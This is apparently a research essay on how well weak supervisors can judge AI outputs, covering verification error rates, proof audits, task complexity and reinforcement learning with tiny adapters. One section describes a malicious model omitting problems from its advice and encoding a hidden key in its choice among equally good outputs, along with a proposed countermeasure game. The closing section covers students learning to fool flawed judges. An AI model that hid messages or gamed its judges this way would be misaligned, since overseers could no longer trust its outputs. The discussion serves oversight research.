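A program's text determines what it does, but people often judge a program by running it. If it passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, it probably fails on fewer than 0.3% of inputs like the ones in the tests. But if a program fails on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests miss the fault 90% of the time. If it misbehaves on only one particular 64-bit input, as a deliberate back door might, a billion random tests have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it.

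A supervisor can instead ask for a formal proof that the program is correct, but then has to state what "correct" means. Suppose the program has to sort a list, and the supervisor requires a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the supervisor also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. The complete requirement for sorting is short, but writing down everything the user wants from a large application can be as much work as writing the program, and the user may not know all of it in advance.

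Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, suggests dividing the work differently in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says that people are not good at finding all the bugs in code, but find it much easier to judge whether something is a bug once another model has pointed it out. To confirm one reported bug, the supervisor may need to understand only one function or run one input. But if the critic reports nothing, that is good evidence that the program is safe only if the critic usually finds such bugs, which is hard for a weak supervisor to know.

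The hospital plan depended on ten facts that its prompt did not supply, each equally likely to go either way. A judge who knows all ten can check a plan in minutes. Suppose the judge knows only seven and accepts any plan that fits them, while the student chooses at random among the 1,024 possible plans. The judge accepts one plan in 128, and one in eight of the accepted plans works. Even an excellent planner who reads every word cannot judge better than this, because the other three facts are about the hospital and are not in the plan.

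The supervisor could also carry out the plan and see whether it works. That takes little expertise, but the verdict comes only after the hospital has borne the consequences. The plan may also succeed by luck. If the generator works that weekend, a plan that ignored it looks as good as one with a backup.

### When correct outputs are rare

Most of the outputs a judge sees from a student attempting a hard task are wrong. Suppose the student's prior success rate is $\alpha = 0.001$ and the judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are correct and 99,900 are incorrect. The judge accepts 95 of the correct ones and 4,995 of the incorrect ones, so only 95 of the 5,090 accepted outputs, about 1.9%, are correct.

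In general, if the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of correct outputs and a fraction $f$ of incorrect ones, then

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\alpha t}{\alpha t + (1-\alpha) f}.$$

For most accepted outputs to be correct, $f$ must be below $\alpha t/(1-\alpha)$, which is about 0.1% here. For 95% of them to be correct, $f$ must be about 0.005%, which means accepting only one in 20,000 incorrect outputs. Each of the judge's verdicts carries about 0.004 bits, compared with 0.011 bits for a judge who never makes mistakes.

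| Prior success rate $\alpha$ | Accepted outputs that are correct | Bits per verdict | False-accept rate at which half would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.71 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.30 | 10.6% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 0.037 | 0.96% |
| 0.001 | 1.9% | 0.004 | 0.095% |

A class label with a 5% error rate is right 95% of the time, whatever the share of true statements. But if only one statement in 1,000 were true, just 1.9% of the statements this judge labelled "true" would be true. That low share comes from the rarity of true statements, not from output length. The many correct "false" labels would still give the student the right answer for those statements, whereas correctly rejecting a proof leaves the student without one.

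Training on the outputs this judge accepts makes the problem worse, because 98% of them are wrong and all of those were convincing enough to pass. Suppose the judge always makes the same mistakes, and the student learns to write only outputs the judge accepts, while its relative preferences among those outputs stay the same. Its success rate then rises from 0.1% to 1.9%, and more verdicts from the same judge cannot raise it further.

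Adding judges can help if their mistakes are independent. If two such judges must both accept an output, 27% of accepted outputs are correct, and with three judges 87% are. But readers often miss the same subtle step, and three who do are no better than one. A proof that fools one careful reader is probably more likely than average to fool the next.

The same judge's approvals become more reliable as the student improves, because fewer of the outputs it sees are wrong. To know how far to trust an accepted output, we therefore need to know how often the student fails. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and Sutherland argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model did not solve. His reason is open science, but the failures would also help outsiders estimate how likely an unchecked manuscript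 is to be right.

### How often errors get past checkers

Recent audits of accepted items show that careful people and strict programs both let errors through. The audits count how many accepted items were wrong, which isn't enough to calculate the judge's false-accept rate, because that also depends on how many wrong items the judge caught.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements from a leading mathematics journal. After people had written and reviewed the Lean versions, AI models audited them and found mistakes in 11. For another seven, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. The team confirmed the findings by hand and fixed the errors. Nobody has reported more since the release, but that doesn't show how many the models missed. Contributors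 to FormalConjectures, a larger repository, have merged 511 corrections to its 3,604 formal statements.

Journals' reviewers also miss errors. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined the computer calculations behind a published theorem and found 11 defects that affect the proof. The journal version had corrected none of them. Zheng concludes that the published calculations don't prove the theorem, although it may well be true. Errors in a published proof can often be repaired. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that formalizing a theorem in quantum complexity theory revealed a typographical error that had weakened one condition. The published proof required $k$ to be at least $md$, but a later step needed at least $400\,md$. The conclusion still held after this and some smaller repairs.

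AI tools can find such errors in published work. The system in *KAPPA* (2026) uses language models and Lean to check proofs in statistics papers. In one paper, it found a lemma whose proof used a condition that the lemma did not assume. It then proved in Lean that the conclusion holds without that condition. That paper's published correction makes the same two points.

Checkers also raise false alarms. When reviewers examined the proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026, one audit reported an error in a lemma about quantum games. The manuscript's condition concerned the probability of failure, which it marked with a bar over a symbol. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer judged a formula that was not in the manuscript. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the auditors withdrew the claim and confirmed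 no substantive error in any of the main results.

An audit of a system that translates whole research papers into Lean shows why the share of correct outputs can be a poor measure of the judge. All of the Lean projects in *Paper2Lean* (2026) passed the computer's check, and experts then found that 473 of 494 items (about 96%) were faithful to the original papers. The check had also accepted the other 21, so it gave no information about faithfulness, and the 96% reflects how well the system translates.

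### What the judge does not check

The same applies to everything that a judge ignores. Suppose half of a student's programs work, and a judge who tests only whether they work accepts that half. If 5% of the working programs and 1% of the others have a security hole, the share with a hole is 3% before selection and 5% after it. The share rises even though the judge never rewarded security holes, because in this example programs with holes are more likely to work.

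Even an accurate verdict does not change the student's preferences among acceptable outputs. In the proof with a text surprisal of 1,200 bits, those preferences account for about 1,190 bits. Most of those bits reflect harmless choices such as notation, but in a program or a research plan some can reflect choices that matter to the supervisor.

*Unexploitable search*, a post from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers a student that uses this freedom on purpose. A malicious model could give researchers sound advice on which experiments to run next while systematically leaving out problems they had overlooked. It could also use its choice among equally good outputs to send a hidden message. A program with 128 places where two versions are equally good can encode a 128-bit encryption key and still pass a judge who accepts any working version.

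A student that picks at random among all good outputs, in proportion to their scores, cannot hide a message in its choice. But the researchers expect that training a model to do this exactly is infeasible in most cases. Simply rewarding randomness is also flawed, because the model can vary its variable names and keep everything important the same.

They propose a game between two models instead. Before the writer produces an output, a challenger secretly chooses a test that marks some outputs as bad. The writer wins if the test doesn't mark its output. Otherwise, the challenger wins only if it can produce an unmarked output that scores about as well. A writer that always favours one kind of output is easy to beat when other kinds score about as well. With unlimited computation, the writer's best strategy is to spread its outputs evenly over all high-scoring ones. If every bad output has a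 good one near it with a similar score, at least half of the writer's outputs will then be good.

A critic objected that this could make an honest model worse. If the challenger can also use the reverse of any test, it can mark good behaviour as "bad", and a model that would always have behaved well may have to behave badly half the time. One of the researchers replied that a writer under this pressure would struggle to pursue the same hidden goal across many tasks, but doubted that the method could prevent every bad output, such as code with back doors. In another reply, one of the researchers proposed testing the game by training a model on code with security holes and then seeing whether the game removes the habit. The post reports no experiments with the game.

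Another suggestion in the discussion is to penalize the student for writing things that a capable person would be unlikely to write. This targets suspicious choices more directly, but it requires people who do the task well enough to be worth imitating. The critic also argued that the research-advice example is a problem only if the judge cannot recognize the omission. Otherwise, a judge who saw two answers side by side would prefer the one that mentioned the overlooked problem. The student is then free only in the choices that the judge can't assess even with a good explanation.

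### Can more data make up for a narrow channel?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that more labels cannot overcome a supervisor's limited ability to judge and communicate. In the paper's model, a person has some target in mind, forms a judgment about it, and expresses the judgment in a signal such as a label. Each stage can transmit only so much information, and by the data-processing inequality the student gets no more than the narrower stage allows. If there are $M$ equally likely targets, the signal carries at most $C$ bits about the target on average, and missing the target counts as a complete failure, then

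$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With 1,024 targets and a one-bit signal, the student is wrong at least 80% of the time. The bound on success gives a much stronger limit here, since one bit can at most double the 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly. An error rate of 10% would require a signal of at least 8 bits. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot lower the limit.

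This conclusion depends on the assumption, made in Cao's model, that every example has a new target and the student gets one signal about it. A thousand labels then cover a thousand different targets, and no label helps with the next target. The facts in the hospital example fit this model fairly well.

But supervisors often want the same thing from every output, such as valid proofs. If every label is a separate observation of one fixed target, $n$ labels can carry up to $nC$ bits about it. Replacing $C$ with $nC$ in the formula removes the limit after 9 perfect one-bit labels, or 76 labels with 30% random errors. The student may need more labels than that to find the target, but the argument no longer rules out success.

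More data does fail in a case that Cao's theorem does not cover. Suppose the supervisor forms one judgment $H$ about the target $U$ and bases every label on it. For example, the supervisor may have decided that proofs that cite many theorems are more reliable. Then, apart from what the student already knows,

$$I(U; Y_1, \dots, Y_n) \;\le\; I(U; H)$$

for any number of labels $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$. As with any systematic error, more labels can't correct the belief. Cao's theorem assumes that the supervisor's judgments are independent from one example to the next, which rules out a persistent misunderstanding of this kind. The claim that more data can't help is therefore right about supervisors who keep making the same mistake, for a different reason than the one in the proof. It is wrong about supervisors who are merely noisy or brief.

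### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for supervising strong models assume that recognizing a good output is easier than writing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two examples. A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but little time to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team years to build, but a person can quickly check whether it works.

Some alignment researchers think such examples are misleading. Puzzles like sudoku belong to a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so they can't show that checking is easy in general. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. The writer can choose a simple program that obviously stops, while a judge has to deal with any program they are given. Similarly, people can see whether a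 website loads but not whether it protects their data, and non-experts may not know which questions to ask.

A supervisor need not be able to judge every possible output. Someone who asked for a program that stops, and received one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic, could refuse it and ask for something simpler. Similarly, suppose a judge accepts only proofs that are very easy to follow, and that these include 10% of the correct proofs and 0.001% of the incorrect ones. At $\alpha = 0.001$, about 91% of accepted proofs are correct, but the student has to write about 9,000 proofs for each one accepted. Strictness can therefore solve the problem of rare successes, but it requires more attempts and rejects correct proofs that are hard to follow.

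This works only if some correct outputs are easy to recognize as correct. That is plausible for mathematics but less so for security, for example, where a simple program with a subtle hole may look just like a secure one. The strict judge in the example also needs a false-accept rate 5,000 times lower than the earlier judge's, and training a student on the verdicts will push it toward the outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

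A weak supervisor must be able to check the particular output with few enough mistakes, given how often the student is wrong. So comparing the effort of checking with the effort of producing may be the wrong test. Checking a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations may take a hundredth of the effort of finding it and still be far beyond the supervisor's ability.

The student can also do some of the work that makes its output checkable. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. With about a fifth more time, the model produced a proof that could be checked mechanically, so people had to read only the statement instead of the long proof. A hospital's plan can't be checked this way, because formalizing it would not show the judge whether the generator works.

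## How much of the answer pretrained models already hold

A pretrained model that already holds more of the answer needs less information from supervision. To find out how much pretrained models are missing, researchers have looked for the shortest addition that makes a model good at a task, and have trained models on very little feedback or even random feedback. Nearly all of this work uses tasks whose answers a computer can check.

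### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school arithmetic, for instance, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score on average:

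$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

A program that solves 90% of the word problems from scratch is presumably very long, because it has to understand English. It may be much shorter if it can use the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model. The shortest such program has length $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, and the reduction is the information that the model contains about the task:

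$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

If the shortest program were a billion bits long without the model and 10,000 bits with it, the model would supply all but 10,000 of those billion bits.

The surprisal of success measures how far a student is from solving one problem. Conditional complexity measures how much information the student needs to solve all problems of one kind. A supervisor has to supply this information, such as a method or an answer format, only once.

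Under this definition, a model can't contain more information about a task than the length of its compressed weights, because a program without access to the model could include a copy of it. The definition also ignores running time, so a short program that finds proofs by checking every possible text counts as a complete solution to theorem proving. No model therefore contains much information, in this sense, about proving theorems.

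### Turning supervision into a program

No procedure can compute task complexity exactly, but any program that reaches the target score sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore searched for short Python programs, using three kinds of supervision:

- Training data. The program contains some worked examples and trains the model on them before it answers any questions. The examples take up little space because the program stores them in a code built from the model's own predictions, so their length is their surprisal under the model.
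- Adapters. The program contains a small set of extra weights, which the researchers trained beforehand. Most adapters take 16 bits per weight.
- Prompts. The program leaves the model unchanged and puts a few worked examples before each question, sometimes with an explanation of the task.

The Python script itself adds about 2,000 to 8,400 bits. The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). The tasks were grade-school arithmetic from the GSM8K collection, English-to-French translation, and instructions that a computer can check, such as "use only lowercase". BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

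| Pretrained model and task | Score without a program | Program length | Score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, arithmetic | below 30% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, arithmetic | below 30% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, translation | 22.6 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3 7B, arithmetic | below 30% | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, its best |
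| Olmo3 7B, instructions | not stated | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3, arithmetic | below 30% | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

In the first row, the script takes up at least 2,000 of the 4,358 bits. That leaves at most about 2,300 bits for prompts or training data, roughly the text surprisal of two 500-token proofs. Pretraining made the difference, since a copy of Olmo3 7B with random weights never got above 1.1% on arithmetic or 26.6% on instructions with the same methods.

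The 6.2 gigabytes in the last row are far more information than SmolLM3 was missing. Its 3 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take almost exactly that much space, so the program must have stored a new copy of the whole model. The compressed arithmetic training data take only about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A program more than 1,000 times shorter could contain those data, repeat the same training, and presumably reach the same score. The size of a change to a model's weights can therefore be a poor measure of the information that produced it.

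After post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, SmolLM3's best scores rose to 82.8% on arithmetic and 70.5% on instructions. Lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) then made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that, after post-training, less than a kilobyte is enough for strong performance. But SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, about 150 gigabytes of data, including material based on the training sets for both tasks. The weights may therefore have come to hold much of the information that the program previously had to supply.

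These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. The lengths also exclude Python's libraries, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues count as part of the machine. This rule would allow a whole program to be hidden in a library, though the researchers did not do this. They had no way to estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the complexity without a model, so they measured only the information that had to be added to each model and could not calculate how much it already contained about a task.

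The program's length also leaves out the search for the program, and this omission matters more for a weak supervisor. The researchers trained the arithmetic adapters on 395,000 worked examples but counted only the size of the finished adapters. A short program therefore shows that the student needs little information, but it doesn't show that a supervisor without those examples could find the program.

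### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues showed that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions well. They proposed that models learn almost all of their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches them which format to use with people. Vergara-Browne and colleagues developed task complexity to settle the argument over this proposal, which became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

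Critics pointed out that the hypothesis doesn't define knowledge or ability. Raghavendra and colleagues took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score, and found this generally false. Chen and colleagues treated knowledge as superficial if training only a model's last layer could bring it out, and found that reasoning tasks need more than that.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that a short program can reach a high score without reaching the best one. Their 151-kilobyte program took Olmo3 32B to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that, so the remaining 21.6% may take far more information. They also found that training only the last layer of Olmo3 7B produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, which makes it a poor test of what the model knows. Their version of the hypothesis is that, for many complex tasks, a short program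 is enough given access to a pretrained model. They don't specify how short the program must be or how high the score, so this version describes a trade-off more than it makes a claim that an experiment could refute.

### Reinforcement learning with small adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to build adapters. It leaves the model's weight matrices unchanged and adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices, whose width is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, training adjusts a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix through 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

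Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters did as well as training the whole model in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. The lab chose Llama-3.1-8B for its main runs because Qwen, a popular alternative, was pretrained on data that improves performance on mathematics, which would have made it harder to tell what the model learned from the rewards.

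A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. The run on the MATH problems provided at most 320,000 bits of reward, so the adapter had plenty of room to store them all. Thinking Machines Lab made the same comparison for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million training episodes. The lab predicted that a low-rank adapter could replicate the result, but did not test this. DeepSeek's episodes came in groups of 16 attempts at the same question. If every question had a single correct answer, the rewards for a group had at most 17 possible outcomes, because either one of up to 16 different answers was correct or none was. Each group therefore provided at most $\log_2 17 \approx 4.1$ bits, which lowers the limit for the whole run to about 1.4 million bits.

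These experiments are consistent with the bit count but test it only weakly, because an adapter ten times larger than necessary should work. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller adapters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses fixed random numbers to combine the two strongest directions in each weight matrix. Training adjusts only how much of each combination to add, and all layers can share the same few adjustments. They used it for reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained.

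| Trained parameters | Size at 16 bits each | Score on MATH-500 | Average over six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 15 gigabytes | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement from training the whole model, and training 196 produced 87% of it. The paper also reports a score of 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters, but this result is harder to interpret because the paper gives the score before training as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. The gain was therefore either 15 points or about 3.

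With only 120 parameters, fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 84% on GSM8K, while reinforcement learning reached 95%. Fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has to store everything in the solutions, including irrelevant details, because nothing in training indicates which parts matter. This fits the earlier example of a proof in which only 10 of 1,200 bits concerned validity, since a tiny adapter has room for those 10 bits but not for the other 1,190.

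Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores, and tiny updates did little for small models. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same result. Morris and colleagues think the models may already have the knowledge and only need to change their style, for example by writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics and caution that the results may not extend to science or creative writing.

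The result of training fits in 26 bytes, but the training used far more information. Each run made three passes over thousands of problems, and the researchers tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and kept the best.

Other experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a simple change to a model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the changes to almost all of a model's linear layers are close to rank 1. In *Tina*, adapters were enough to improve the reasoning of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an adapter that changed less than 0.5% of a model's parameters and, on two mathematics tests, matched a version trained by reinforcement learning. The adapter learned from only 100 problems, but it did so by imitating the fully trained version, so its supervision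 also includes the training that version received.

### Which words change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes the text a model writes. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base answered correctly in 10.0% of attempts, and a version trained by reinforcement learning did so in 19.3%.

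They then let the pretrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at about 4% of positions. It raised the pretrained model's accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%.

The trained model nearly always started its solutions with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the pretrained model start with that word and write the rest itself, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain. A single word from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most 16.6 bits, and the same word was used for all 120 problems. The supervisor doesn't need to understand the mathematics to supply the word, but someone has to discover that it works. Here, the word came from a model that had already been trained.

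The later replacements helped more than the first word, and their information is harder to count in bits. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, of which about 250 came from the trained model, which selected them to suit the problem. Rules such as inserting "Wait" at certain points did not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the trained model and making the pretrained model favour the solutions to which it already gave the highest probability. This helped on the easier MATH-500 problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

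Given 16 attempts at each of these problems, the pretrained model solved 30% of them at least once, compared with 40% for the trained model. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that pretrained models catch up with their trained versions when given enough attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already find. The evidence is weaker for problems that the pretrained model never solves in any feasible number of attempts.

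### Training on one example

Morris and colleagues summarize *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) as showing that a model can learn from one example in certain settings. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that training on such a problem worked better than training on larger datasets. A problem that the researchers constructed to combine several subjects worked even better than problems from existing collections.

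The verdicts in such a run carry very little information. Suppose the answer to the problem is a whole number below 1,000. Each verdict depends only on the student's attempt and that number, so even a million verdicts carry at most 10 bits about it. If the student gave the right answer one time in ten before training, the verdicts carry at most a few bits. The researchers add some information by choosing the problem, up to another 10 bits if they tested 1,000 candidates and kept the best. The student also learns from the problem's text what kind of task to practise. Any other improvement, including in physics, must come from the student's earlier training and its own practice.

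### Random rewards and familiar tests

Models other than OLMo-2 have also improved after training on random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, describes the best-known case. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on whether the answer was right. On this evidence alone, almost three quarters of the gain did not depend on knowing which answers were right.

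The main objection is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards did little for a version of Llama3.1-8B or made it worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

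Part of the improvement may also have come from formatting. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt wording, and that the original experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a small gain on LiveMathBench, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. We would expect this if training mostly taught the model to present its answers properly, which a supervisor could have explained in one sentence.

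Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from soon after the start of the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen data. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written those answers, the earlier one improved by 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one by 13.7. The training signal was identical, so the difference came from what the models already had. Neither memorized answers nor format fully explains these results.

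Mao and colleagues describe three phases in a model's development. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly improve the model. Later in pretraining, correct rewards work well, but random rewards still have little effect. Once training on chosen data begins, random rewards can also produce large gains. These phases show that a model can partly develop a skill long before a test reveals it, but that rewards can't bring out a skill the model doesn't yet have.

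*Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for the gains on Qwen: the model memorized the tests, a detail of the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has, or the model is strong in general. According to the review, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. All three explanations attribute the gains to the student, but they predict different things for a new problem. A model that has memorized the answers to a test will need almost no supervision on that test and may need a lot on the next one.

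### Why so few bits can be enough

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord argues that reinforcement learning is inefficient, relying on his figure of 3 bits per token in pretraining. As a check, he estimates that GPT-4 has about 30 trillion bits of storage and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. This check is generous because it assumes that each parameter stores about 30 bits, while Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which networks stored about 2. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times as much per token as a single pass-or-fail reward provides for a 10,000-token attempt.

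Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its narrowness. Earlier systems that learned by trial and error became superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. In his view, today's reasoning models improve at the mathematics and programming that developers choose to train them on, while pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. He therefore expects fewer unplanned abilities as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The gains in physics and chemistry from training on a single mathematics problem are some evidence against this, although those subjects are close to mathematics.

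The speculative reply to Ord is that a reward's few bits are all about the task. It also assumes that most of the bits in ordinary text are not. Predicting the next word of a web page teaches a model about many things, and only a small part of that helps with a particular task. On Ord's figures, 10,000 tokens of text provide about 30,000 bits, and 10,000 tokens of reinforcement learning provide at most one. Rewards provide more useful information per token only if less than one in 30,000 of the text's bits helps with the task. That is plausible for random web pages but much less so for worked solutions to similar problems. No one appears to have measured this fraction.

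The tiny-adapter experiments support part of this reply, since fine-tuning on solutions needed much larger updates than reinforcement learning did. But they measured how much a model has to store, while Ord is concerned with how much computation it takes to determine what to store.

Ord's argument and the reply are compatible if the pretrained model is already close to success. Both sides accept that rewards teach very little to a model that almost never succeeds. If one attempt in a million succeeds and each takes 10,000 tokens, the model has to write about 10 billion tokens to produce its first success. This is one reason developers now train the model on chosen data first, so that it succeeds some of the time before they start giving rewards.

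### Small updates under an unsound verdict

These experiments measured how little supervision a student needs when its answers are almost always graded correctly. A computer can check an arithmetic answer against the correct number, or check that a text is all lowercase. The worked examples in the programs were also mostly correct. But a correct final answer can come from invalid reasoning, so a high score on these tests doesn't measure how often a model can write a valid proof.

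When the judge makes mistakes, a student that needs few bits to write correct outputs may need even fewer to write outputs that only look correct. For the student that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a correct output has a surprisal of 10 bits. The earlier judge, who accepted 5% of incorrect outputs, accepted about 5.1% of everything this student wrote, so an accepted output has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. Training on that judge's verdicts pushes the student toward accepted outputs, which are mostly wrong.

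Whether a student learns to exploit a judge depends on what it already knows. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a model can't learn from rewards to fool a checker if it is too weak to write the kind of output that would do so. It also reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating even after researchers prompted it toward cheating, while Qwen models of similar size did not.
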